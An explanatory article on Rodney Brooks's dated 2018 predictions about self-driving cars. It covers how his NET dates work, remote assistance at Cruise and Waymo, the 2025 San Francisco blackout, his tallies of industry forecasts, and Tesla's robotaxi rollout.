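# Rodney Brooks's Dated Predictions on Self-Driving Cars and His Yearly Scorecards

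## The January 2018 list and how its dates work

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist. He directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI. On 1 January 2018 he published a blog post, *My Dated Predictions*, which predicted events in self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and space travel and gave a date for each. The dates run as far as 2050. Every New Year's Day since then, he has posted a scorecard grading the predictions.

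Expectations for self-driving cars were high in 2017. That November, John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, told a conference in Lisbon that "Fully self-driving cars are here", according to the prepared text quoted in Carolyn Said's *Look, Ma, No Driver! Waymo Robot Cars In Arizona Go Fully Autonomous* (2017). Waymo had just taken the backup driver out of the front seat of its minivans around Chandler, Arizona. An employee still rode in the back and could trigger an emergency shutdown, according to Robohub's *Top Robocar news of 2017* (2018). Uber and Tesla were testing too, and Tesla was taking advance orders for a "full self-driving" upgrade, as Bellis recalled in *The hype cycle of autonomous vehicles* (2019). Company executives had given their own dates for driverless cars, most of them no later than 2021. Brooks later called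 this "irrational exuberance" in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021). People expected truck drivers to lose their jobs and roads to become safe almost at once, and he wanted to temper those expectations.

### The basic terms

A robotaxi service sells rides to passengers in cars with no driver on board. A safety driver is an employee in the car who can take over or stop it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' draft rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), place the test driver behind the wheel, ready to take control immediately. Companies have also used an employee in the passenger seat who can only stop the car.

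People can also help from a distance, and California now distinguishes two ways of doing so, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In remote driving, a person elsewhere does some or all of the driving in real time. In remote assistance, a person gives the car advice or a new goal when it meets a situation its software cannot handle, but the software keeps steering and braking. Brooks (2025) gave the example of telling the car to pull into the next lane and go around a truck that is not going to move.

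Level 4 is part of a scale of driving automation maintained by the engineering society SAE International. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road safety regulator, describes a Level 4 system as fully responsible for driving within limited service areas, with no need for a human driver. A Level 5 system does the same on all roads in all conditions.

The 2018 post defines a flying car in some detail but, oddly, offers no comparable definition of a driverless car. Someone in office clothes, with a few hours of special training and no pilot's licence, must be able to travel 100 miles in the flying car without filing a plan. For driverless cars, Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Level 4 had been implicit. His first scorecard had come closer to a test, requiring that no human driver be in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely" (Brooks, 2019).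 That wording clearly rules out remote driving but doesn't settle whether remote assistance is allowed, which is the central question in the later dispute over his grades.

### The rows and their years

Brooks used three kinds of date. NET, "no earlier than", means that the event will not happen before the stated year. BY means that it will have happened by the stated year. Where he gave both, he expected the event to happen between the two years. NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. He chose this 32-year horizon because he would then be 95 and, he suspected, too tired to keep arguing about who had been right.

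In the post, Brooks committed to leaving his predictions in public view and answering for them. A year later he said he would not edit the original, even to fix typos, and would try to review it every January for 32 years, "if I last that long". His scorecards repeat the tables with an added column for what had happened since. The driverless-car rows are below, with the years he first gave.

| Event | Date in the 2018 post | Brooks's remark at the time |
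|---|---|---|
| A public freeway has a dedicated lane for cars in truly driverless mode | NET 2021 | His bet was the leftmost lane of Highway 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley |
| In such a lane, cars communicate and drive closer together and faster than the law allows people to drive | NET 2024 | None |
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up and drop-off points and limits on weather and time of day | NET 2022 | The stopping points will resemble bus stops |
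| Such services in ten major US cities, over a wider area, with the cars also in use with drivers at other times | NET 2025 | Depends on sensors becoming cheap |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | A very slow start; several companies may share stopping points |
| Driverless package delivery vehicles in very restricted parts of a major US city | NET 2023 | Roads must be wide enough for others to pass a stopped vehicle |
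| A profitable garage where certain brands of car park themselves, away from people | NET 2023 | The incentive is denser parking |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off, even within a restricted area | NET 2032 | Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already do this |
| Driverless taxis on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | Unless those areas ban parking and human drivers first |
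| A major city closes a sizeable area to parking and to cars with drivers | NET 2027, BY 2031 | The tide starts to turn towards driverless cars |
| Most US cities have most of their downtown under such rules | NET 2045 | None |
| A car with a built-in answer to the trolley problem (whom to harm when harm is unavoidable) has an accident in which that answer comes into play | NIML | The film *I, Robot* has a variation of it |

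The same table also has three rows on flying cars, two on the share of electric cars in US sales, and one on moving private cars through tunnels on high-speed pallets. Later copies do not always match the original. Brooks retired the long tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), which gives NET 2021 for the first taxi service, where the original has 2022.

The list puts taxi services in one city in 2022, ten in 2025 and fifty in 2028. A service that stops wherever the passenger likes comes only in 2032, a decade after one with fixed stops. When a reader commented that the order of the inventions was more informative than their dates, Brooks replied that sequencing had "definitely" been part of his analysis.

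Nearly all of these predictions concern the United States. In the comments under the post, Brooks admitted to a US bias because he was mostly debating Americans about the future there, and said other countries might do some things first. A robotaxi service in a Chinese city doesn't count for or against a prediction about a major US city. The prediction about closing part of a city to human drivers doesn't specify a country, and by July 2026 Brooks thought only Singapore might still meet its 2031 date.

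### How Brooks chose the years

Brooks based his predictions on what already existed. If nobody had demonstrated a technology in a laboratory, he put it "a long, long way off", even if physics allowed it. If it existed only as prototypes, he thought it was still a long way off. If versions of it were already in use at scale and needed only gradual improvement, he thought it might come before too long, provided people wanted it.

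Electric cars are at the easy end. Manufacturers have more than a century of experience with brakes, windows and steering, and an electric car keeps most of that unchanged. Reusable rockets are hard to build, but they are easy in the same sense because engineers had already developed more than 20 families of liquid-fuelled rockets. Hyperloop, a scheme to send passenger capsules through long tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, is at the hard end. Nobody had demonstrated anything close to it, including how to seal the capsules or reach one stuck a hundred miles from a station. Brooks gave a regular Hyperloop service between two cities a NIML ("not in my lifetime").

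Driverless cars fell between these extremes. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had an autonomous van drive 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour, with people inside but their hands off the controls. After thirty more years of research, Waymo put unoccupied cars on the roads around Phoenix, only weeks before Brooks wrote. Those decades had produced many prototypes but no deployment at scale, and most of the work had gone into the driving itself, with little of it on how a taxi deals with passengers and streets.

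Two cases in the post explain why he then added time. The first is IPv6, a newer version of the internet's addressing system. The older version, IPv4, has room for only about four billion addresses, and engineers had defined the replacement by 1996. In 2010, the target for moving all traffic to IPv6 was 2012, but in 2014, 99 per cent of traffic still ran on IPv4. At the end of 2017, the share on IPv6 ranged from under 2 to just over 20 per cent, depending on the kind of traffic. There was no technical obstacle to the move. Brooks applied his own rules of thumb (how fast people replace equipment, how mature the solution is, how much anyone needs it) and found that they would have led him to predict universal adoption by about 2010. The method he was about to use for his forecasts had therefore been too optimistic in this case.

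The second case is Falcon Heavy, a large rocket from SpaceX. SpaceX announced it in April 2011 and expected a first flight in 2013. The rocket first reached a launch pad on 28 December 2017, four days before the post went up. Its first flight was then due in 2018, so the expected two-year wait had grown to seven. In his scorecard of January 2026, Brooks counted 11 successful flights since then, so SpaceX did deliver the rocket it had announced, but years later than it expected.

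In August 2026, Brooks put rough durations on the stages in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimated that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread and hardware takes longer, and that a technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of deployment at scale. He thinks forecasters go wrong by mistaking the speed of one stage for the speed of another.

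Every row is also subject to a condition that Brooks set out in the text above the table. He wrote that his milestones "are not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and that the true test would come when the owners of driverless taxis were making money. Only the parking-garage row repeats this condition, with the word "profitable", so anyone who reads the table alone will think the taxi predictions require less than they do.

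### What a NET date risks

NET 2022 means that the event will not happen before 2022. The prediction is wrong if the event happens in 2021, but it holds if the event happens in 2022, in 2045 or never. Under the colour rules Brooks set out in 2019, a NET date turns red, for too pessimistic, if the event comes early, and green once the years before the date have passed without it. A BY date, by contrast, fails if the event comes late.

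It follows that an early NET is the safe kind and a late NET the bold kind. Suppose Brooks had written NET 2040 for the first restricted taxi service, where he actually wrote NET 2022. His real date left him exposed for four years, from 2018 to 2021. The later one would have exposed him for 22. Any launch that refutes NET 2022 refutes NET 2040 as well, and NET 2040 carries the further risk of a launch in between:

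P(T < 2040) = P(T < 2022) + P(2022 ≤ T < 2040)

Events soon tested both terms. In October 2020 Waymo opened its service in Chandler to the public with nobody in the driver's seat. That was inside the four-year window, but Chandler is a suburb of Phoenix, and Brooks refused to count the service because Waymo still had remote overseers. In August 2023 California's utilities regulator approved round-the-clock commercial service by Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors, according to the California State Assembly paper. That was too late to contradict NET 2022. Cruise's service in San Francisco would have proved NET 2040 wrong 16 years early if a car counts as driverless whenever nobody aboard can drive it, but not if remote help disqualifies the car. The requirement of a viable business also counts against Cruise, since General Motors gave it up in 2024.

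A NET date that holds deserves more credit if other people expected the event sooner. In an invented example, an enthusiast in January 2018 gives an 80 per cent chance of a driverless taxi service launching before 2022, and a sceptic gives 10 per cent. The enthusiast therefore gives NET 2022 a 20 per cent chance of holding and the sceptic gives it 90 per cent, so if it holds, the evidence favours the sceptic by 4.5 to 1. NET 2019 would be much less informative. Even the enthusiast might give only a 5 per cent chance of a launch within the year, against the sceptic's 1 per cent, and the ratio would be 99 to 95. A forecaster could get many such dates right while telling readers almost nothing. NET 2022 was worth writing down because executives in 2018 were promising driverless cars by 2021.

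The wording of a row matters as much as its year, because each added condition leaves fewer events that could refute a NET prediction. Taken literally, the ten-city row requires that the robotaxis in those cities also work with human drivers at other times. If a company had run purely driverless fleets in ten cities in 2024, someone could still have argued that the prediction held.

A NET date also doesn't penalise a forecaster for optimism. Brooks now regards his dates for people on Mars, NET 2032 and NET 2036, as "wildly optimistic", but still expects to mark them as "having been not wrong". IPv6 is relevant here too, because a method that tends to produce dates too early will produce NET dates that hold. Among the driverless-car rows, only the one for a closed city area, dated BY 2031, can fail because the event happens too late.

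## Why Brooks expected deployment to be slow

For a year before he made his dated predictions, Brooks had been arguing that driverless cars would come slowly. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars* (January 2017), he accepted that engineers would have reasonable Level 4 systems "in the not too distant future", but he thought trouble with pedestrians and other drivers would then confine the cars to limited areas.

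### Pedestrians, police and blocked streets

His example was Cambridgeport, the part of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he lived. People there cross the road wherever they like, but they first look at the driver to make sure they've been seen. In nearby Central Square, pedestrians at a busy crossing sometimes hold back and wave a patient driver through. Because an empty car can't return a look or a nod, Brooks thought it would have to give way to everybody, might wait at a crossing for hours, and would earn the contempt of the drivers stuck behind it. He also expected private owners to misuse their cars, for instance by having them circle the block during an errand. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, he wrote that these difficulties would appear only months or years after the cars reached the market. The robotaxi companies run their own fleets, so his worry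 about private owners remains largely untested.

Brooks's *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, also from 2017, describes situations that a driver resolves by understanding what other people are doing. On a one-way street too narrow for passing, the right response to a stopped vehicle depends on why it has stopped. A gentle honk will move a driver who is texting, but it is useless against a delivery truck and rude to someone helping a frail passenger. One morning Brooks found his only legal turn closed by construction and a small orange "No Entry" sign, and he had to drive the wrong way down a one-way street to get out. An empty car would also have to follow a police officer's hand signals while ignoring a teenager who imitates them. A tow-truck operator would need to know that the car won't drive off while he is underneath it attaching chains.

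In the comments, Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, called this a popular error. He argued that the development teams already knew about anything Brooks could notice in a few months, and that they put each odd event into a simulator and tested the software on a thousand variations of it. In the remaining rare cases, the car could call a control centre, where a person would look through its cameras and decide what to do. The fleet could also avoid difficult roads. Brooks replied that the people building those simulators agreed with him that the rare cases would take a long time to work through. He said his neighbourhood had no easy roads to stick to, and he thought driverless cars might be thirty years away there.

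Another reader suggested remote drivers, and Brooks guessed that they would be "part of the solution". He had already seen hospital robots that called a control centre when they got into trouble, and port cranes in Singapore that a remote operator guided through the last few metres. Six years later, though, he objected to Cruise's use of remote help for its cars.

Brooks later took almost 40 rides with Cruise in San Francisco, nearly all of them in 2023. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III*, Brooks (2023) described waits of over twenty minutes and a car that drove past him as the app cancelled his ride. Cruise never picked him up at his house, and sometimes sent him to a pickup point two blocks away. By late 2023 the cars had improved in crowded restaurant districts, where they would stop in a traffic lane as an Uber driver does. On the quiet streets near his home, they still would stop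 only where they could pull into a space, even when there was no traffic to block. On his last ride, in October 2023, he thought for a moment that he was about to be in a terrible accident.

The incident that most closely matched his 2017 essay happened in November 2025. A FedEx truck had stopped outside his house on a steep, narrow San Francisco street, and its driver was moving a nine-foot load that stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks had to walk straight at it three times to make it back up. After a pause, the car turned partway round, stopped for a few seconds, and drove off uphill. He inferred that a remote worker had told it where to go. He thought any human driver would have turned around at the start.

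This is one person's experience, and Brooks can't know what the car would have done if he had stayed out of its way. Waymo was by then giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, so cases like this had not stopped it from operating in San Francisco. Brooks's first essay had named parts of that city as a place where early services might work. Templeton had correctly said that companies would use remote staff to handle whatever the software could not. He had also expected to see the cars in Cambridge soon, but Waymo still had no service there in January 2026.

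### Roads built for driverless cars

Brooks thought cities would change their streets if these were too difficult for driverless cars. In his 2018 post, he compared the change to the shift from horse-drawn carriages to the first motor cars, which required paved roads and new ways of refuelling and repair. He expected special lanes, areas closed to human drivers, and new rules for parking and picking people up. Several predictions on his list describe these changes.

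Driverless trains offered some evidence for Brooks's view that deployment would be slow. In early 2017 he counted only fifteen fully driverless train systems in the United States, most in airports and all on tracks separated from people and other vehicles. If railways needed that much protection, cars on open streets would presumably need some too. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, Brooks (2023) added canals, ports, freeways and air traffic control as cases where a new kind of transport had required new infrastructure. He thought the industry's promises had ended discussion of how to equip roads for driverless cars, and that equipping them would have brought the cars "much more quickly".

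Robotaxi services grew without any of this, and they run on ordinary streets among human drivers. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) conceded that he had perhaps been "projecting my solution" onto the industry. By then he was sure that the dedicated freeway lane and the self-parking garage would not happen, because nobody was working on them. A consortium had worked on automated highways in 1997, but such projects disappeared once companies believed that the car could do everything itself. Brooks still thought both ideas were feasible, and asked whether he deserved credit for predicting delays to things that nobody was trying to build.

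Brooks's own example of IPv6 should have made him doubtful about special lanes. The new internet addresses spread slowly because so many separate organisations had to change equipment they shared, and special lanes would need the same kind of agreement among cities, states and carmakers. A company can improve its cars with far less cooperation. Templeton took this view of traffic lights in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, and thought better cameras might well be enough to read them. Brooks was right, however, that services would start in restricted areas of certain cities, as Cruise and Waymo did.

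### The people behind an empty car

According to Brooks (2024), the point of a driverless taxi is that the company doesn't have to pay a driver. He was therefore shocked when the *New York Times* reported on 3 November 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle and that staff stepped in to help every 2.5 to 5 miles. Brooks had thought the cars he was riding in drove themselves, and he was embarrassed that Cruise had fooled him.

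Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied the next day that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. He said the mileage figure counted how often a car opened a session. The car resolved many of these itself before anyone looked. Many others were requests for confirmation that took seconds, though some involved guiding the car through a tricky situation. He believed the staffing figure included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. Cruise also kept more remote staff than its small fleet needed on average, to handle local bursts of demand.

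The two sets of figures can both be true. At an assumed average of 10 miles an hour, a session every 2.5 to 5 miles means one every 15 to 30 minutes. If assistance takes 2 to 4 per cent of that time, each session lasts between 18 and 72 seconds. In his 2023 account of his rides, Brooks wrote that people were intervening in almost 5 per cent of rides, but Vogt's percentage was a share of driving time. With a session every few miles, a much larger share of rides would have included at least one.

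Vogt's percentages also show how much labour the arrangement could save. If a car needs help for a fraction *p* of the time, one assistant who is always busy can cover 1/*p* cars:

1 / 0.04 = 25 cars
1 / 0.02 = 50 cars

Even 1.5 workers per car, if that counted everyone on the payroll, is fewer than a conventional taxi needs, since keeping one on the road around the clock takes just over four drivers working 40 hours a week. But a taxi driver also closes the doors, keeps the car clean and deals with breakdowns. Brooks wrote in 2026 that Waymo pays gig workers around $20, through an app called Honk, for jobs such as shutting a door a passenger has left open.

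No company can run with 25 to 50 cars per assistant and keep every assistant always busy, because requests for help don't arrive evenly. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help 3 per cent of the time, at unrelated moments. On average 30 need it at once, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a team of 46 assistants would almost always be enough. The calculation fails when one event makes many cars need help together. If a fifth of them do, the 46 assistants get 200 requests at once.

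### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and late answers added to the congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told city supervisors that the cars had coped in the early stages and that the trouble grew as the blackout lasted into the evening.

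Wang's *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (2026) reported that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some other accounts described these as more than 1,500 stalled cars. That is probably too many, since an August 2025 estimate put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800, and some cars must have stopped more than once. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reported that Waymos had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's emergency line. A state law due to take effect that July required companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

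Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Bryant Walker Smith wrote on the website of Stanford CIS, a law school centre for internet research, that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone had to free them in the right order. He added that remote assistance that deals with each car separately may not be able to do that.

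Waymo responded mainly by sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they request confirmation less often and cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also told the supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but wouldn't say how many people it had added. Brooks compared the confirmation checks to a debugging feature that engineers should have made unnecessary before deploying at scale. He also asked what would happen in an earthquake, when the mobile network might fail and support workers might be looking after themselves. Waymo says a car that loses contact can still drive to a safe place and pull over. But in December many cars sat in the road waiting for a response, so it's unclear whether they would pull over in an earthquake.

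### What Waymo's figures imply

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the companies don't advertise how often remote staff help, but that "it is believed to be every few miles". He named no source, and the figure resembles the one for Cruise in 2023. The next month Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often it happens, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered only that the frequency "varies". Waymo wrote, in a letter published with Aurora's, that requests per mile had fallen materially and that its cars resolved the vast majority of them before an agent answered.

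Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which each week drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which is within the range that Vogt's percentages imply, although not all 3,000 cars are on the road at once.

These numbers allow a rough check on Brooks's belief. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, or 340 for each of the 70 agents. If the cars asked for help every four miles, each agent would receive 85 requests an hour and have about 42 seconds for each, and less at busy times. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts only seconds, so 70 agents could handle a request every few miles. The staffing figures are therefore consistent with Brooks's belief, but they are also consistent with far fewer requests, such as one every 40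 miles. If the cars do resolve most requests themselves, people give advice much less often than the cars ask for it.

When remote agents do give advice, it can affect safety. Markey's office cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would reject dangerous advice.

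In March 2025, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks predicted that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would determine whether self-driving cars succeed or companies abandon them in the United States. "No one else matters", he wrote, which left out Tesla. He expected the rate of human intervention to be the key metric because it would determine profitability. The forecast runs to 1 January 2036. He later gave a mostly financial reason for counting only these two companies, arguing that if both failed, nobody else would be able to raise the capital to try again.

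Waymo's figures cast doubt on Brooks's claim about profitability, at least if "intervention" means remote assistance. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride. A taxi driver works for the whole ride and the drive to the pick-up. Remote assistance is therefore unlikely to decide whether Waymo makes money. Brooks's claim is stronger if "intervention" also covers roadside rescues and the spare staff needed for a night like 20 December, but Waymo hasn't published those costs.

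### From a working car to a large fleet

Brooks's last argument applies to any technology. Getting something to work at scale, he wrote in August 2026, is "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work for the first few dozen customers. He illustrated this with his own encounters with self-driving cars. In 1987 he sat through a talk about Dickmanns's van on a freeway near Munich. The 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the US defence research agency DARPA, persuaded people that such cars might be practical. He first rode in one of Google's cars in 2012. By August 2026 he was riding in Waymos in San Francisco, where he said the company had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles. That may be the number allowed rather than the number in use, since Waymo had reported 3,000 cars nationwide in February. The night before he wrote, a Waymo dropped him off somewhere other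 than his house, even though he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

Robot map-making followed a similar course. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks recalled publishing a paper in 1985 on how a robot can correct its map when it recognises a place it has visited before. Hundreds of people then worked on the problem, and solutions took about thirty years to start becoming practical. Such examples show that long delays are common, but Brooks picked them to make that point, so they don't show how often a technology spreads faster.

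A reader of the August essay asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, and suggested that the car took 50 years to become commonplace but that a new technology might now take ten with generative AI. Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake" and said that people want to believe they are living at a special moment. His reply explains why someone might hold the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. One case in his own January 2026 scorecard supports the reader: SpaceX's Falcon 9 went from 46 total launches to 582 in eight years, which Brooks admitted he had not foreseen.

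Waymo's fleet is a more direct test than rockets. It had 1,500 cars in May 2025 and about 3,000 nine months later. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach 1 per cent of the roughly 260 million cars in the United States in a little over seven years. Brooks objects that people assume such growth will continue, when supply chains and customer support have to grow along with the fleet.

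## How the scorecards grade the industry's forecasts

Brooks also grades other people's forecasts. On 27 March 2017 he copied a list of predictions from Driverless Future, a website that tracked forecasts about self-driving cars, and made it into a slide for his talks. He printed the slide with his own marks on it in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), and has reprinted it every January since.

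Each line of the slide is one forecast, with the year it was made in parentheses and the promised year in blue. In 2020 a thin red arrow meant the promised year had passed without the forecast coming true. A thick orange arrow meant the company had since given a later date or backed away from the forecast. Daimler got an orange arrow because its chairman said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025, and a later chief executive announced a "reality check" in November 2019. In later scorecards Brooks replaced the red arrows with red or pink shading. He wrote in January 2024 that the forecasts were for Level 4 or Level 5 cars, and that he had expected none of them to come true on time.

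### Totals that don't add up

| Scorecard | Due and missed | Total forecasts | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 12 | 21 | 9, of which 3 were for 2021 |
| January 2022 | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| January 2024 | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| January 2026 | 18 | 20 | 2 |

Twelve misses plus the three forecasts for 2021 make 15, but a year later Brooks counted 17. In January 2025 he shaded Jaguar Land Rover's forecast for 2024 and said three more were due in 2025. Those four should have brought the count to 21 by January 2026, but Brooks gave 18. He doesn't explain the discrepancies in any of the posts. The number of forecasts still open is consistent throughout, so the problem is in his count of missed ones.

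The source list, Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, suggests the right figures. It has 26 entries, and Brooks mentioned that "a couple more at the end" wouldn't fit on his slide. If the last three are left off, and Tesla's forecast of October 2014 counts as 2020, then 17 of the remaining 23 fall due by the end of 2021, which matches the count he gave in 2022. The match isn't proof, because the page has changed since his snapshot (its Nvidia entry dates from October 2017). But the correct count for January 2026 is probably 21 of 23. The two still open are probably an insurance executive's estimate of 2028 to 2032 and Uber's forecast of a driverless fleet by 2030, though Uber gave away its self-driving division and $400 million in cash in December 2020.

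### What four of the forecasters had promised

Ford missed its 2021 target. ITPro's *Ford to mass-produce driverless cars in 2021* reported that Mark Fields, who then ran the company, had promised to put cars without steering wheels or pedals on the road by 2021, and that customers would be able to hail them like taxis. Ford invested $1 billion in the start-up Argo AI in 2017, according to Emerj, and Volkswagen later became a partner. Brooks (2023) wrote that the two carmakers shut Argo down in 2022 after spending $3.6 billion, and that Ford had concluded that keeping 2,000 people on the project was not the best way to serve its customers.

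The list's 2017 entry for Audi dates from October 2014, when a company spokesman said the next A8 saloon would be capable of fully autonomous driving. The A8 that appeared in 2017 needed a driver. By January of that year, another Audi executive was promising a self-driving car for 2020, and that forecast is also on the list.

The Volkswagen and General Motors entries are weaker because neither includes a promise by the company about its own cars. Volkswagen's head of digital strategy expected the first self-driving cars on the market by 2019, but did not claim that they would be Volkswagens. At a 2016 conference, GM's head of foresight said most people in the industry now expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner.

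### Whether "none" is right

In January 2026, Brooks wrote that none of the industry's forecasts due by then had come true, even late. Whether he was right depends partly on the definition of "driverless". A loose definition requires only that nobody in the car can drive it, while a strict one also rules out remote help.

On the loose reading, the GM forecast came true because Waymo's public service in Chandler put self-driving cars on the road in 2020. Volkswagen's forecast also came true on that reading, about a year late, if a taxi ride counts as being "on the market". Jaguar Land Rover's research director said in 2014 that fully autonomous driving would happen for Jaguar and Land Rover within ten years. Within about that time, Waymo was running a fleet of Jaguars with nobody at the wheel, but Waymo had supplied the driving system and nobody could buy one of these driverless cars.

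Most of the companies that promised their own product missed their dates on either reading. By those dates, Ford, Audi, BMW, Nissan and Tesla had no car for sale or hire that could operate without a driver. Brooks's "none" is therefore a fair verdict on those companies' promises, but it is too sweeping for the general expectations unless the reader accepts the strict reading.

### Was the list typical?

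A second tally gives much the same dates, so Brooks did not pick an unusually optimistic month or website. The accounting firm BDO averaged the industry's predictions in 2018. Robotics and Automation News' *New study by BDO shows when driverless cars will arrive* (2018) reported average dates of June 2021 for carmakers and March 2020 for ride-hailing companies and technology suppliers. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* had reported earlier that large carmakers were starting to make the kind of forecasts that had previously come from Silicon Valley.

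The 23 lines are not fully independent, however. Ford probably accounts for three of them, and Audi, Nissan and Tesla for two each. A site that collects dates also includes only forecasts from people willing to name one, and a company that expected decades of work had little to announce. If the reconstruction above is right, the slide also omits Google, whose co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that its driverless cars would be on the market by 2018. On the loose reading, Waymo met that goal about two years late, a much better record than Ford's.

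Carmakers had long been setting dates for self-driving cars. In his January 2022 scorecard, Brooks took a list of GM's promises from Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*. GM promised autonomous vehicles by 1960 at the 1939 World's Fair, and promised them again at the 1964 fair. In 2010, GM and its Chinese partner SAIC gave 2030 as the date. In its 2017 sustainability report, GM looked forward to "zero crashes". GM's subsidiary Cruise then postponed a driverless service planned for San Francisco in 2019. Cruise had cost $10 billion by the time GM closed it.

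### Tesla

In October 2014 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected that within five or six years people could get in a car, go to sleep and wake up at their destination. He expected regulators to need another two or three years. Eleven months later he moved his date for the car itself earlier, to 2018.

The promise Brooks has mocked most came on 23 April 2019, when Musk said that Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020 and that they would be much cheaper than Uber or Lyft. Customers were supposed to supply the cars by putting their own Teslas to work (Schock 2026, *Tesla*). Brooks and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat every such taxi on the road at the end of 2020, but there were none. Musk had meanwhile predicted Level 5 autonomy for 2020, and in December he predicted full autonomy for 2021. Brooks still counted no robo-taxis in January 2023.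 When Musk said in 2024 that unsupervised driving would start in Texas and California the following year, Brooks noted that Musk had now made that prediction 11 years in a row.

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, vetted passengers, and an employee in the front passenger seat. By October it had reported at least seven accidents. Musk said that month that the Austin fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, and in November he said it would double, to about 60. He also wanted to open in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston before 2026, but Tesla opened in none of them. Based on this evidence, Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". He thought a taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment and might never appear.

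Later events count against that judgement. Musk announced in January that the monitors were leaving the Austin cars. The change appears to have taken about seven months to reach the whole fleet, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese report of tracking data given to The Verge. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reached the same cautious conclusion on 20 August. At the 3 September launch in Austin of the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, Tesla announced that its fleet had passed one million miles without a monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By early November the service ran without staff on board in seven cities: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Fort Worth. Three of those were on Musk's list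 for 2025.

Brooks was slow to adjust. In mid-2026 he still counted only two companies in the United States, Waymo and Zoox, and wrote that Tesla's taxis all had human drivers in them or in a chase car right behind. Tesla's mileage figures suggest that some of its taxis ran with no human driver inside, but they don't show whether a chase car followed, because "unsupervised" only means that no monitor is in the car.

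His view on scale was better supported. Tesla's cars drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week in October, but in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, Lambert (2026) found that Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally. The Cybercab was also limited at first. In September it couldn't use highways, and one rider in Austin said a 10-minute trip had taken 70 minutes, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*.

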